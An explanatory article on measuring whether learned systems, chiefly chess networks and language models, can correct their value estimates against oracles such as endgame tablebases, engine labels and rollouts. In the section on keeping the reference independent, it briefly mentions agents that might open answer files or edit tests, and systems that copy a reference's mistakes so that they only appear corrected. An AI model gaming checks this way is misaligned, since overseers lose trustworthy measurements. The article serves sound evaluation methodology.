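# Testing whether a learned system can correct its own value estimates against an external oracle

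## What is being tested when a system's value estimates are compared with an oracle?

Many learned systems produce a *value estimate*, a number for how good their situation is. A chess program estimates the expected result from each position it considers, and a language model can estimate the probability that its own answer is right. To test whether a system can correct these estimates, an experimenter compares them with correct values from an independent source, the oracle, lets the system revise them, and compares again. If the gap has shrunk, the system may have corrected itself, but it may also have made a lucky guess, picked up a hint from the oracle, or learned to imitate it.

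This ability needs measuring because current methods depend on it. *Introducing Nous*, Pebblebed's account of an experimental chess engine, points out that reasoning models generate many attempts and keep the ones they score highest, and that reinforcement learning (training by reward) often rewards whatever a learned judge prefers. *The Calibration Floor* (Chen, Qu and Wang, 2026) describes having a model revise its own answer as standard practice at answering time and as a building block of methods that train models on their own output. These methods work only if the learned judgments they rely on are good enough. Simple chess endings have an answer key for checking such judgments, which many language tasks lack.

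### Estimates, true values and references

AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, is the clearest example. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) describes a neural network that takes a position *s* and outputs move probabilities and a single number *v*. The rules determine the outcome *z* of each self-play game, which is −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw or +1 for a win, and training adjusts the network to reduce (*z* − *v*)². The average result minimizes the squared error over many games, so *v* comes to approximate the expected outcome, *v* ≈ E[*z* | *s*]. For example, an estimate of 0.6 would fit a position that yields 70 percent wins, 20 percent draws and 10 percent losses.

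Newer networks predict the chances of a win, a draw and a loss separately. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) built one such network into the open-source engine Leela Chess Zero. An engine can combine the three chances into one expected value when its search needs a single number, as *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) describes. This loses information, because a certain draw and a 50% chance each of winning and losing both have an expected value of 0.

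For language models, the usual estimate is P(True). In Anthropic's *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), a model proposes an answer and then evaluates the probability that the answer is correct. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026) describes one way to compute this probability. The experimenter gives the question and the proposed answer back to the same model, asks for "True" or "False", and reads the raw scores that the model assigns to the two words before it writes anything. The logistic function turns the difference between the scores into a probability, so a lead of 2 for "True" gives 0.88. In Phalod's tests, how well this probability separated right answers from wrong ones varied sharply between tasks and models.

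The *true value* is the quantity that the estimate should match, for a stated way of acting from that point on. A test has to specify that way of acting because the true value depends on it. Leela's training compares its value prediction with the final results of games that the engine played against itself, according to *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025). The network therefore learns how the game tends to end when this engine plays both sides, which may differ from how it would end with perfect play. Suppose a position is a theoretical win, but the engine wins it only seven times in ten and draws the rest. If a win counts as 1 and a draw as 0, an estimate of 0.7 is correct for the engine's own play but 0.3 too low for perfect play.

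The true value of a language model's finished answer is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A P(True) of 0.7 is therefore off by at least 0.3 on any single answer. This error alone doesn't make the estimate faulty. Researchers also check *calibration*, which is whether about 70 percent of the answers the model marks 0.7 are right.

A *reference* is any evaluation from outside the system that an experimenter compares with the system's estimate. An *oracle* is a reference that is exact, or that a test treats as exact. In chess, the endgame tablebase is an exact oracle that lists the outcome with best play for every position with at most a small number of pieces. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) notes that computing this outcome is infeasible for both people and engines in most positions with more pieces. For those positions, experimenters use a strong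 engine's evaluation instead.

The *discrepancy* is the system's estimate minus the reference's value for the same item, and the *value error* is the estimate minus the true value. Only the discrepancy can be measured, and it equals the value error only if the reference is exact. Otherwise, errors in the reference look like errors in the system.

### Six endgame positions

*On the Road to Perfection?* (Haque, Wei and Müller, 2021) used tablebases to measure Leela Chess Zero's errors in choosing moves in endings with three and four pieces. The invented example below instead uses a tablebase to check value estimates, where a position's value is its result under best play. A network estimates the values of six positions, then revises its estimates without seeing the tablebase. The experimenter scores both rounds, counting an estimate as right if it is less than 0.5 from the tablebase value.

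| Position | Oracle value | Estimate before | Estimate after | Absolute error before | Absolute error after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 | stays right |
| B | 0 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.2 | wrong to right |
| C | −1 | 0.6 | −0.3 | 1.6 | 0.7 | stays wrong |
| D | 0 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.6 | right to wrong |
| E | +1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.6 | stays wrong |
| F | −1 | −0.9 | −0.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 | stays right |

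The mean absolute error falls from 0.60 to 0.40, but the number of correct estimates stays at three. The errors are averaged as absolute values because the negative discrepancies for A and E would otherwise cancel some of the positive ones. The largest improvement is for C, a lost position whose estimate moves from a probable win to roughly a draw, which is much closer but still wrong. The estimate for D was correctly a draw before the revision and now indicates a win.

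Two rates bring this out. The *correction rate* is the share of initially wrong items that are right after revision, here one in three (B out of B, C and E). The *spoiling rate* is the share of initially right items that are wrong after revision, here also one in three (D out of A, D and F). Together with the initial accuracy *a*, they fix the accuracy afterwards:

accuracy after = *a* × (1 − spoiling rate) + (1 − *a*) × correction rate

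*Confidence v.s. Critique* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) derives this formula under other names. Its "critique score" is the correction rate, and its "confidence level" is one minus the spoiling rate. Its measurements on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, show why a single accuracy figure misleads. GPT-4 Turbo spoiled only 3.2 percent of its right answers and corrected 23.9 percent of its wrong ones, but its accuracy fell from 93.6 to 92.1 percent. Because it had so few wrong answers to correct, it gained only 1.5 points from corrections and lost 3 from spoiled answers. The much weaker Llama3-8B-Instruct spoiled 8.3 percent and corrected 44.9 percent, and its accuracy rose from 71.0 to 78.1 percent. At GPT-4 Turbo's starting accuracy, the correction rate must be nearly fifteen times the spoiling rate for revision to break even.

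Interpreting published results requires checking what each percentage is a share of. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) reports changes as shares of the whole test set. On logic puzzles that involve finding values that make a formula true, Claude Haiku 4.5 moved 17.9 percent of all items from wrong to right. Only 24.3 percent had been wrong initially, so the correction rate was about 74 percent.

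### Four abilities under one name

"Self-correction" covers at least four separate abilities: being accurate in the first place, noticing an error, repairing it, and keeping the repair. GPT-4 Turbo's result shows that initial accuracy is distinct from the other three, since the model that did better on the first attempt gained less from revising.

*Detection* means flagging that an estimate, answer or run is wrong. *Repair* means producing a right replacement once a revision has started. Psychologists who study how people monitor their own thinking have long drawn this line, and Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, carry it over to language models. Chen and colleagues put it into algebra. Suppose a system revises only the items it flags. Then

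correction rate = (share of wrong items flagged) × (share of those that come out right)

spoiling rate = (share of right items flagged) × (share of those that come out wrong)

A system that corrects a third of its errors could be flagging every error and repairing a third of them, or flagging a third and repairing all of those. The first system needs to get better at repairing errors, and the second at detecting them. The experimenter can't distinguish the two cases from scores before and after revision alone, so they also have to record what the system flags.

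Keeping the repair is the ability that tests most often leave out. A chess engine that searches longer may well fix its estimate of one rook ending, but unless its network or memory changes, it will start with the same bad estimate in the next similar ending. Zhang and Lin (2026), in *After the Fix*, looked for such carry-over in agents, language models that act through software tools. They gave an agent the record of a task that an agent had failed and then repaired with feedback, and had it work on a related task. In a set of insurance and consulting workflows, 67 of 100 later tasks succeeded with the full record of the repaired attempt, 23 with the record of the failed attempt alone, and 42 with no record. In a second set, from banking, law and consulting, the corresponding numbers were 41, 42 and 44. Repairs that had passed inspection on their own tasks therefore helped considerably with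 later tasks in the first set, but apparently not in the second.

The comparison with a fresh start is essential here. The first result looks like a gain of 44 points when measured against the failed record alone, but part of that gain only undoes harm the bad record caused.

Agents can also undo their own repairs within a single task. In *SecondChance*, Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) restarted agents just after a mistake. In one test environment, open-weight models given a repair plan corrected the mistake in 57 runs but later undid the correction in 10 of them.

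### What the oracle gives the system

Experiments that all go by the name of self-correction differ in how much of the oracle's knowledge reaches the system.

In the **scoring-only** design, the system receives nothing from the oracle. The experimenter records the system's estimates, lets it revise them by whatever means it has, such as a longer search or a second look at its own answer, and then scores both rounds against the oracle. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) calls the language-model version *intrinsic self-correction*. Of the three designs, only this one tests unaided self-correction, in which the system moves an estimate or answer towards the truth without outside help. A positive result shows at most that the system can do this on items of the kind tested, and only once the experimenter has ruled out luck and scoring artefacts.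 It does not by itself show whether the improvement came from detecting errors or from repairing them, or whether it will last.

The experimenter can give the system **one bit** of feedback, whether its answer is wrong, and let it try again. The system doesn't have to detect the error, so the experiment tests only whether it can repair it. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) uses this design for that purpose, telling the model that its answer is wrong but not where the mistake is.

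One bit of feedback, whether an answer is right or wrong, can raise a score substantially. If the system retries only after a wrong answer, it never replaces a right answer with a wrong one. For this case, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derive in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* that, with initial accuracy *a* and a constant correction rate *c*, accuracy after *t* retries is 1 − (1 − *c*)^*t* × (1 − *a*). This approaches 100 percent for any *c* above zero. For example, someone who knows nothing and guesses among four options is right 25 percent of the time at first. After each "wrong", the guesser picks at random among the other three, so *c* is one third. Accuracy reaches 50 percent after one retry and 90 percent after five.

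Huang and colleagues found that the results of self-correction can depend heavily on whether the model has access to a signal that its answer is correct. On a set of commonsense multiple-choice questions, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 75.8 to 89.7 percent when the correct labels were used to determine when to stop revising. Without the labels, it fell to 38.1 percent after one round.

A fair one-bit test therefore compares the system's rate of correcting its errors with the rate expected from guessing. Tao and colleagues made this comparison on four-option mathematics questions, where a model that drops its rejected answer and guesses among the other three would correct 33.3 percent of its errors on average. Of five models, DeepSeek-R1 (41.3 percent) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (37.2 percent) beat that figure, GPT-4o matched it, and Mistral Large and Llama 3.1 405B corrected only about 17 percent.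 In the endgame example, guessing would correct half the errors on average, because a chess position has three possible results and ruling one out leaves two.

Some experiments give the system more than one bit of feedback. Dokme and colleagues ran every agent unaided, then with notice of an error, then with the error's location, and finally with guidance on the repair. Across their environments, the best model completed 16 percent of recoveries unaided and 27 percent with guidance, so it still failed at most of them with the most help.

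An oracle can provide the correct values as training targets for the system. In *Reinforcement learning with value advice*, Daswani, Sunehag and Hutter (2015) give an agent limited access to an oracle that supplies an action's expected return under the best possible policy, or rule for choosing actions. The agent learns its own policy from these values. They tested the method on three Atari games, using estimates from a tree search in place of the exact values.

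A shrinking discrepancy in this design shows that the system can learn from correction, which is a different ability from finding the correction on its own. If the discrepancy is measured on the training positions, the improvement may show little more than memory. Improvement on new positions is stronger evidence, but the system may still be *fitting the reference*, meaning that it learns to reproduce the oracle's outputs, including its mistakes, without getting better at judging positions.

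## What can serve as the oracle, and how do its own errors distort the result?

A few oracles are exact because someone has computed the correct value for every test item. Most are themselves estimates, from a stronger program, a sample of outcomes or a human judge, and their errors can make the system look better or worse than it is.

### Tablebases and solved games

An endgame tablebase is exact because the program that builds it works backwards from finished games, a method called *retrograde analysis*. For king and rook against king, the program first lists every checkmate. In these positions the player to move has lost. The program then steps back one move at a time and applies two rules:

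- A position is a win for the player to move if at least one move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent.
- A position is a loss if the player has legal moves and all of them lead to positions that are won for the opponent.

The second rule requires knowing the result of every move. *Calculating Ultra-Strong and Extended Solutions for Nine Men's Morris* (2014) describes how a program keeps track of this. For each undecided position, the program stores the number of positions reachable in one move that it has not yet processed. It lowers this count whenever one of them turns out to be a win for the opponent, and a count of zero means the undecided position is a loss. The program stops when neither rule settles any more positions. *Compressed Game Solving* (2024) explains that every position not in the set of wins or the set of losses at that point is a draw.

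A chess engine instead searches forwards a limited number of moves, then estimates who is better in the positions where it stops. Any error in those estimates can reach the final evaluation. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning in games, notes that endings have few enough pieces for a program to compute the exact value without such estimates.

The method guarantees exact values only if the program covers every legal continuation. The chess site Lichess explains in *Op1*, its account of new eight-piece tables, that a capture leads to a seven-piece ending and a pawn promotion to a different eight-piece ending, so the builder has to solve those first. For rook and three pawns against rook and pawn, promotions can lead to 175 other endings. Considering only promotions to a queen reduces this to 8 but makes some values wrong. The Lichess tables avoid the problem by covering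 only positions in which a white and a black pawn block each other's path to promotion. These make up 1.3 percent of all legal eight-piece positions, but about half of those that occur in practical games.

The program can also have bugs. Garrido Merchán (2026), in *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games*, therefore checked a newly written tablebase against outside results before using it to judge a network. For king and rook against king, it contained 175,168 positions with the stronger side to move, the same as an independent public count. Its longest forced mate took 16 moves, which matches a 1970 doctoral thesis.

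Some games have exact values from the first move on, and *Othello is Solved* (Takizawa, 2023) distinguishes three levels of solution. An ultra-weak solution gives only the value of the starting position, a weak solution adds a strategy that achieves this value from the start, and a strong solution covers every position that can arise. The paper solves Othello weakly and proves that perfect play leads to a draw. However, a learner's mistakes can lead to positions for which a weak solution has no ready value. A strong solution covers these positions too, and *Pentago is a First Player Win* (2014) reports one for Pentago, a board game with about 3 × 10¹⁵ positions.

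### Engines as oracles: ChessBench

The largest example of an engine serving as the oracle is ChessBench, a dataset that Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, built from 10 million online games to train networks that play without searching ahead. They labelled the positions with the engine Stockfish 16, which they call their "value oracle". Stockfish had 50 milliseconds to evaluate each position. They also had it evaluate each legal move, again for 50 milliseconds, which produced 15.3 billion further labels. Stockfish gives its evaluations in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn, and the researchers converted these into win percentages:

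win% = 100 / (1 + exp(−0.00368208 × centipawns))

Where Stockfish found a forced mate, it gave no centipawn score, and the label was set to 100 percent. A mate in two and a mate in twenty therefore have the same label.

This oracle was not the strongest player in the study. In a tournament among the programs, the labelling version of Stockfish had an Elo rating of 2711. The same engine reached 2935 when it had about the same total time, 1.5 seconds per position, but could divide it freely among the moves. By the Elo formula, the stronger version would score about 78 percent of the points against the labelling version. Leela Chess Zero, with a short search, reached 2858. Playing strength is not the same as accurate evaluation, but when Leela and a ChessBench label disagree, the error may well be in the label.

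An engine's evaluations also change between versions. In one position from *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022), the evaluations of Stockfish 11 and Stockfish 12, the first version with a neural network, differ by 0.79 pawns, enough to change the expected result of the game. Studies differ in how deeply the engine searches. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a study of how language models evaluate chess positions, takes its reference values from Stockfish 16.1 at depth 10. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, used Stockfish 17.1 at depth 30. They acknowledge that an engine is not ground truth, but argue that it is accurate enough for judging language models, whose errors often involve basic misunderstandings of the board. That argument is reasonable for large errors but becomes weaker as the system being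 tested improves, because the engine's errors then make up more of the difference between the two evaluations.

The pattern of disagreements can help identify their cause. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) describes an attempt to predict Stockfish 8's evaluation score from the internal activity of AlphaZero's network. The positions with the most extreme prediction errors had features in common, which is consistent with a systematic difference in how the two systems evaluate positions rather than random error. One likely reason is that Stockfish searches deeper during exchanges of pieces, so its evaluation formula doesn't need to account for how they will end. AlphaZero's network may account for this, and a comparison with the formula alone would then count the difference as an error by the network.

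### Rollouts, tests, hidden rewards and judges

Outside games with tablebases, an experimenter can often measure a value by letting the system act and recording what happens. Each such run is called a *rollout*, and the sum of its rewards is the return. The average return over many complete rollouts is an unbiased estimate of the current policy's value, meaning its errors average out to zero, but it is noisy. Suppose a system wins half its games from some position and loses the other half, with a win scored as +1 and a loss as −1. The true value is 0, but the average of 100 games is typically off by 0.1, and reducing this to 0.05 takes 400 games. If the revision changes how the system acts, the experimenter also needs new rollouts, because the old ones measure the value of the old policy.

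If a software test is itself correct, a failure proves that the program has a fault, but a pass shows only that the program handles the tested inputs correctly. A proof checker confirms that each step of a proof follows from the previous ones, so its acceptance is a very reliable sign that the formal statement is true. A rejected proof doesn't show that the statement is false, and the checker can't verify that the formal statement matches the original question.

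In a simulated environment, the designer can compute a reward exactly and keep it hidden from the agent. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (Park and Choi, 2026) did this with a count of simulated customer sign-ups. Such a reward exactly measures the objective the designer programmed, which may differ from the one they intended.

When no program can compute the answer, the reference is usually another model or a person. Park and Choi review evidence that language models used as judges favour longer answers, answers in certain positions, and text that resembles their own. The last bias is especially harmful here, because a judge that prefers text like its own is likely to approve of mistakes like its own. A stronger model makes fewer errors, but may still share the ones that the weaker model makes. People also make errors, though their weaknesses differ from those of models.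 *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, which used tablebases to check human chess moves, found that even the best players make a non-trivial number of errors with six or fewer pieces on the board. Human labels are closest to exact when the question is about people, such as which of two essays readers prefer. The main source of error is then asking too few people, or the wrong ones.

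### How reference error changes the measured gap

A little algebra shows what these errors do. Let *v* be the true value, *v* + *e* the system's estimate and *v* + *u* the reference's value. The discrepancy is then *e* − *u*, and its mean square over many items is

E[(*e* − *u*)²] = E[*e*²] + E[*u*²] − 2E[*eu*]

The first term is what the experimenter wants to know. The second is the reference's own error, which always adds to the total. The third depends on how the two sets of errors are related. It is zero if the reference's errors average zero and are unrelated to the system's, and it reduces the total if the system and the reference tend to err in the same direction on the same items.

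The example below uses a system with a typical (root-mean-square) error of 0.30 and a reference with a typical error of 0.20. Both sets of errors average zero.

| Reference | Correlation between the errors | Measured typical discrepancy |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | – | 0.30 |
| Inexact, independent errors | 0 | 0.36 |
| Inexact, some shared errors | 1/3 | 0.30 |
| Inexact, mostly shared errors | 0.9 | 0.15 |

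If the oracle's errors are independent of the system's, the test overstates the system's error by a fifth, and if the two mostly share their errors, the test understates it by half. When the correlation between their errors is one third, these effects cancel and the measured error happens to be correct.

The system and the reference can err in the same direction even if they have nothing in common. A certain win has a value of +1, the top of the scale, so any error on it must be an underestimate. Suppose the system estimates such a position at 0.6 and an engine estimates it at 0.7. The discrepancy between them is only −0.1, but the system's value error is −0.4. An exact reference avoids this problem, which makes tablebases particularly useful for positions with a decided result.

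Measuring the change in the system's error rather than its level removes some of these distortions. Suppose the system halves its root-mean-square error from 0.30 to 0.15, while the independent reference keeps an error of 0.20. The measured discrepancy falls from 0.36 to 0.25, or by less than a third, which understates the improvement. The mean *squared* discrepancy, however, falls by 0.0675 whether or not the reference is exact, because the reference's contribution, E[*u*²], is the same before and after and cancels. With rollouts, the experimenter can also remove the noise directly by averaging two separate batches for each item and comparing the system's estimate with each average. This gives two discrepancies with independent reference errors *u*₁ and *u*₂. If these errors average zero and are unrelated to the system's errors, the average product of the two discrepancies is E[*e*²], the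 system's mean squared error.

Neither method works for shared mistakes, which can make a system appear to have corrected itself when it hasn't. Suppose a system and a reference each have a typical error of 0.20 and their errors are initially unrelated, so the measured discrepancy is 0.28. If the system then learns to copy the reference perfectly, the discrepancy falls to zero, but the system's typical error is still 0.20 because it has replaced its own mistakes with the reference's. An experimenter who sees only the discrepancy can't tell this from a perfect correction, though planting deliberate mistakes in the reference can expose the copying.

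### Mismatches that look like error

The system and the reference can also disagree when both are right, because they measure different things. For example, an estimate can be right for an engine's own play but wrong for perfect play, because the two follow different *policies*. The gap in results between the two policies can be very large. Garrido Merchán tested a network with king and rook against king, and it forced mate in only 0.57 percent of its games against a strong defence, although perfect play forces mate within 16 moves from any winning position.

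Win percentages derived from engine evaluations can also reflect the policy of human players, which is easy to overlook. ChessBench computes its win percentages with a formula from Lichess. According to *Expected Score of Grandmasters based on Evaluation*, a post on the site, Lichess based the formula on games between players rated about 2300 there, and it underestimates how often grandmasters win from a good position in slower games. A ChessBench label therefore combines Stockfish's evaluation with the results of human online players, and does not describe the results of perfect play or of the network that learns from it.

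The other cause is a difference in scale. Stockfish's centipawns no longer measure material. According to Stockfish's *WDL model*, which describes how the project calculates the chances of a win, draw or loss, an advantage of 100 centipawns at move 32 means the engine has a 50 percent chance of beating itself from that position. An evaluation of zero means a nearly certain draw, according to Stockfish's FAQ. The Lichess formula converts 100 centipawns to 59 percent and zero to 50 percent, which makes sense only if a draw counts as half a win. On a scale from −1 to +1, the Lichess figure for 100 centipawns is about 0.18, while Stockfish's is about 0.5 if nearly all the games it doesn't win are draws. The choice of formula creates a gap of about 0.32, as large as the typical error of the system in the example above. Part of this gap is a policy mismatch, since the two formulas describe different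 players.

To compare Stockfish with Leela, *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) converts Stockfish's centipawns into chances of a win, draw or loss, using the engine's own function, and then into Leela's scale. Even with this conversion, the experiment requires the same version of Stockfish throughout. NextChessMove's *Dev Builds » 20260901-1504* (2026), a record of Stockfish's development versions, lists a change that affects only the displayed centipawns and win-draw-loss figures. An experimenter who updated the engine between the first and second measurements could see the discrepancy change even though neither the system nor the engine's play had changed.

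The scale also determines which errors count most. Under the ChessBench formula, a drop from 300 centipawns to zero lowers the win percentage by 25 points, but a drop from 1,000 to 700 lowers it by fewer than 5. Lichess says it uses win percentages because losing 300 centipawns is a major blunder in an equal position but almost irrelevant in a won one. Pleiss and colleagues chose centipawns because they wanted to distinguish better from worse moves in positions that are already decided, where win percentages barely change.

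Exact oracles can have mismatched scales, too. For the starting position of Othello on a 4 × 4 board, Garrido Merchán's oracle gave a value of −1, while another oracle, which an AI agent had written separately, gave −8. Both values correctly indicate that the first player loses, but they differ because the first oracle recorded only the result and the second recorded the margin in discs.

### Keeping the reference independent

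Mistakes that the oracle shares with the system are the most misleading kind, so the oracle should be independent of the system. It should come from separate data and a separate method, and the system should not be able to read or influence it.

It is hard to keep the test data independent of the training data. ChessBench's test positions come from different games than its training positions, but Stockfish labelled both in the same way. A network that has learned one of Stockfish's typical mistakes will therefore score well for repeating it in the test. A newer engine may not be an independent source either, because, as Ruoss and colleagues note, Stockfish 16's network learned from the evaluations of an earlier Stockfish. With language models, the experimenter usually doesn't know what the training data contained. Pleiss and colleagues treat every position with seven or fewer pieces as one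 that a model might have memorized, because tablebases include them all. They created unfamiliar positions by placing up to 22 pieces on random squares, but these have far too many pieces for a tablebase, so there is no exact reference for them.

Using a separate method for the oracle matters because two programs that evaluate positions in the same way may make the same mistakes. Garrido Merchán's tablebase shares no code or data with the network it is used to test, and it computes values backwards from checkmate, while the network chooses a move without looking ahead. These differences make the two unlikely to share errors.

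The third requirement matters most for agents, which may be able to open the file with the answers or edit the tests. Park and Choi kept their sign-up counter on a separate network and confirmed before every run that the agent could not reach it. When other AI agents repeated Garrido Merchán's work, their instructions forbade them to use the original oracles, and a search of one agent's code found no references to the original. Information can also leak through experimenters. If they repeatedly use the same oracle to choose among versions of a system, they tend to select versions that share the oracle's mistakes, even if the system never sees a score.

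### When an exact reference measures the wrong thing

A reference can be exact and independent and still not measure what the experimenter cares about. In the *ChessQA* (2025) benchmark, language models estimate Stockfish's evaluation of a position by choosing from five values between −400 and 400 centipawns. Stockfish's number is the right answer by definition, so a model that recognized a mistake by Stockfish and gave the position's real value would be marked wrong.

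The new Lichess tables can list a position as a win even though a real game could end in a draw under the fifty-move rule, which allows a draw after fifty moves without a capture or pawn move. A tablebase also gives all drawn positions the same value, whether the opponent can hold the draw easily or has to find a series of difficult moves. A system that learned to set its opponents harder problems would win more games, but a comparison with the tablebase would show no improvement.

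Tablebases also cover only the end of the game. Pleiss and colleagues simulated 50 games with strong moves on both sides, and the number of pieces did not begin to fall below eight until around move 49, and then only in some of the games. Even if a network has corrected its estimates for these endings, an experimenter has no exact measurement for the earlier positions that make up most of the game.

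## Can a system's agreement with itself replace an outside reference?

When there is no tablebase or answer key, developers often check whether the system's estimates are consistent with each other, whether its repeated answers agree, or whether it rates its own work as correct. These checks can prove that some estimates are wrong and remove some of the errors, but they can't show that an estimate is right, because a system that makes the same mistake every time can pass them.

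### Checking a fuel gauge against itself

Philosophers call this problem *bootstrapping*. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* presents the standard example, which Jonathan Vogel published in 2000. A driver named Roxanne has a fuel gauge that is in fact highly reliable, but she knows nothing about its reliability. She simply believes its readings, and then reasons as follows:

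1. The gauge reads "full". She can see this.
2. The tank is full. She believes this because of the reading.
3. On this occasion, therefore, the gauge reads "full" and the tank is full, so the reading is correct.
4. She repeats the procedure on many other days, at many fuel levels, and finds a correct reading every time.
5. She concludes that the gauge is reliable.

She has learned nothing about the gauge, even though no single step looks wrong. Her eyesight is good, the gauge is accurate, and people learn most things by generalizing from many cases. But step 3 compares the gauge's reading with itself, so the two sides would match every time even if the gauge were stuck at "full".

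Vogel used the example against *reliabilism*, the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. All of Roxanne's processes are reliable, so the theory implies that she ends up knowing that her gauge works. Stewart Cohen argued in 2002 that any theory makes such knowledge too easy if it lets people learn things from a source before they know that the source is reliable. The natural remedy is to require that they establish the source's reliability first, but this seems to rule out knowing anything at all, because they would need a second source to check the first, a third to check the second, and so on without end.

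*Epistemic Circularity* (Alston, 1986) examines cases in which there seems to be no other source to check against. To check someone's belief that there is a goldfinch outside the window, another person has to look, study a photograph, or read an instrument, and all of these rely on sense perception again. Suppose 97 percent of a large sample of perceptual beliefs pass this check. An argument from this result to the reliability of perception doesn't include its conclusion among its premises, but nobody could accept those premises without already trusting perception in practice. Alston called this *epistemic circularity*. He called a source *basic* if every otherwise good argument for its reliability uses premises from the source itself. Sense perception, memory and reasoning are plausible examples.

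Philosophers disagree about how much the circularity weakens the argument. Alston thought it did less harm than it seems to. If people can be justified in trusting perception without first proving it reliable, then the 97 percent record does support the conclusion, and the argument is useless only for persuading someone who doubts perception. Alston's account doesn't explain Roxanne's mistake, since nobody in her story doubts the gauge. He later pointed out that the same defence would let a record compiled by crystal-gazing establish that crystal-gazing is reliable, provided that it is.

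A more useful diagnosis is that Roxanne would have reached the same conclusion with a bad gauge, so her belief is not *sensitive* to the truth. *Reliabilism, Bootstrapping, and Epistemic Circularity* discusses a related reply on behalf of reliabilism, that bootstrapping is itself an unreliable process because it approves good and bad sources alike and so often produces false beliefs. The sensitivity test also rules out some ordinary knowledge that people gain by induction, and it has an exception that matters for machines. Alvin Goldman suggested that if people's eyesight failed at random, it would produce many contradictory beliefs, so they would stop trusting it. They would not notice errors that followed a consistent pattern.

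Other philosophers accept that some trust has to come before any evidence. Crispin Wright held that people are entitled to rely on their basic sources because no inquiry could begin otherwise. Critics reply that this makes trust practical but doesn't make the sources accurate. *Easy Knowledge, Circularity, and the Puzzle of Reliability Knowledge* (2019) argues that perceptual knowledge and knowledge of perception's reliability depend on each other simultaneously, and that this circularity is harmless. Douven and Kelp, in *Proper bootstrapping*, argue that bootstrapping needs only modest restrictions, not a complete ban. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy article concludes that no solution is completely satisfactory.

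Experimenters who test learned systems can often avoid the problem. A tablebase provides independent evidence of a chess network's accuracy, so the network is not a basic source in Alston's sense. Roxanne could likewise drain her tank and compare the gauge with the meter on a petrol pump as she refills it. Without an independent check, it may still be reasonable to rely on a system's estimates, but that doesn't show how large their errors are.

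### The Bellman error

In reinforcement learning, value estimates have to fit together over time. The value of an action is the reward it brings plus the value of what follows, multiplied by a discount factor γ slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Let *Q*(*s*, *a*) be the estimate for action *a* in state *s*, *r* the reward, and *s*′ and *a*′ the next state and action. Then

Bellman error = *Q*(*s*, *a*) − E[*r* + γ*Q*(*s*′, *a*′)]

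A developer can compute this from recorded experience without an oracle, and so may want to use it to measure accuracy. Unlike Roxanne's comparison, it can give a poor result, because the rewards come from the environment. But the system's own estimates appear on both sides, so errors they share largely cancel.

Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, work out how much. Write each estimate as the true value plus a value error Δ. The true values satisfy the equation exactly and drop out, which leaves

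Bellman error = Δ(*s*, *a*) − γE[Δ(*s*′, *a*′)]

If every estimate is 10 too high and γ is 0.99, the Bellman error is only 10 − 0.99 × 10 = 0.1. If each estimate is instead 10 too high or 10 too low at random, the average size of the Bellman error is 10. The value errors are equally large in both cases, but the Bellman error is a hundred times smaller when every estimate is too high. If the task ends, the full error of 10 appears at the last step, because the remaining value after it is zero by definition. In a run of 1,000 steps, the Bellman error is still only 0.1 at the other 999.

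The true value error is the average Bellman error over everything that follows, with later steps counting for less, divided by 1 − γ. In the example this is 0.1 / 0.01 = 10. So if the Bellman error is exactly zero everywhere the policy can lead, the estimates there are correct. But a small Bellman error doesn't guarantee a small value error. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that with γ at 0.99, an average absolute Bellman error of 1 is compatible with an average value error anywhere from about 0.5 to 100.

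A Bellman error of zero is little evidence that the value estimates are correct if the data leave out part of what can happen, as recorded data usually do. The paper illustrates this with two states, A and B, and no rewards, so all true values are 0. The data contain the step from A to B but nothing after it. A system can then value B at 100 and A at 99. With a discount factor of 0.99, the Bellman error is zero because 99 = 0 + 0.99 × 100, but the estimate for A is 99 too high. Any other pair of values in the same ratio also gives zero error, so infinitely many wrong solutions fit the data.

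To test whether this happens in practice, Fujimoto and colleagues estimated the value of expert policies for five simulated robots. The simulator has no randomness, so they could compute Bellman errors exactly, and they obtained true values from rollouts. One method, Bellman residual minimization, directly reduces the Bellman error and can change the estimates on either side of the equation to do so. Another, fitted Q-evaluation, holds the right-hand side fixed for a while, trains the left-hand side to match it, and then updates the right-hand side. The table gives their results for the humanoid robot, with training data from either the expert or a version of it with a high level of random noise in its actions.

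| Method | Training data | Mean squared Bellman error | Value error, as a share of the average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bellman residual minimization | Expert | 1.11 | 6% |
| Bellman residual minimization | Noisy expert | 0.07 | 63% |
| Fitted Q-evaluation | Expert | 45.58 | 2% |
| Fitted Q-evaluation | Noisy expert | 483.69 | 10% |

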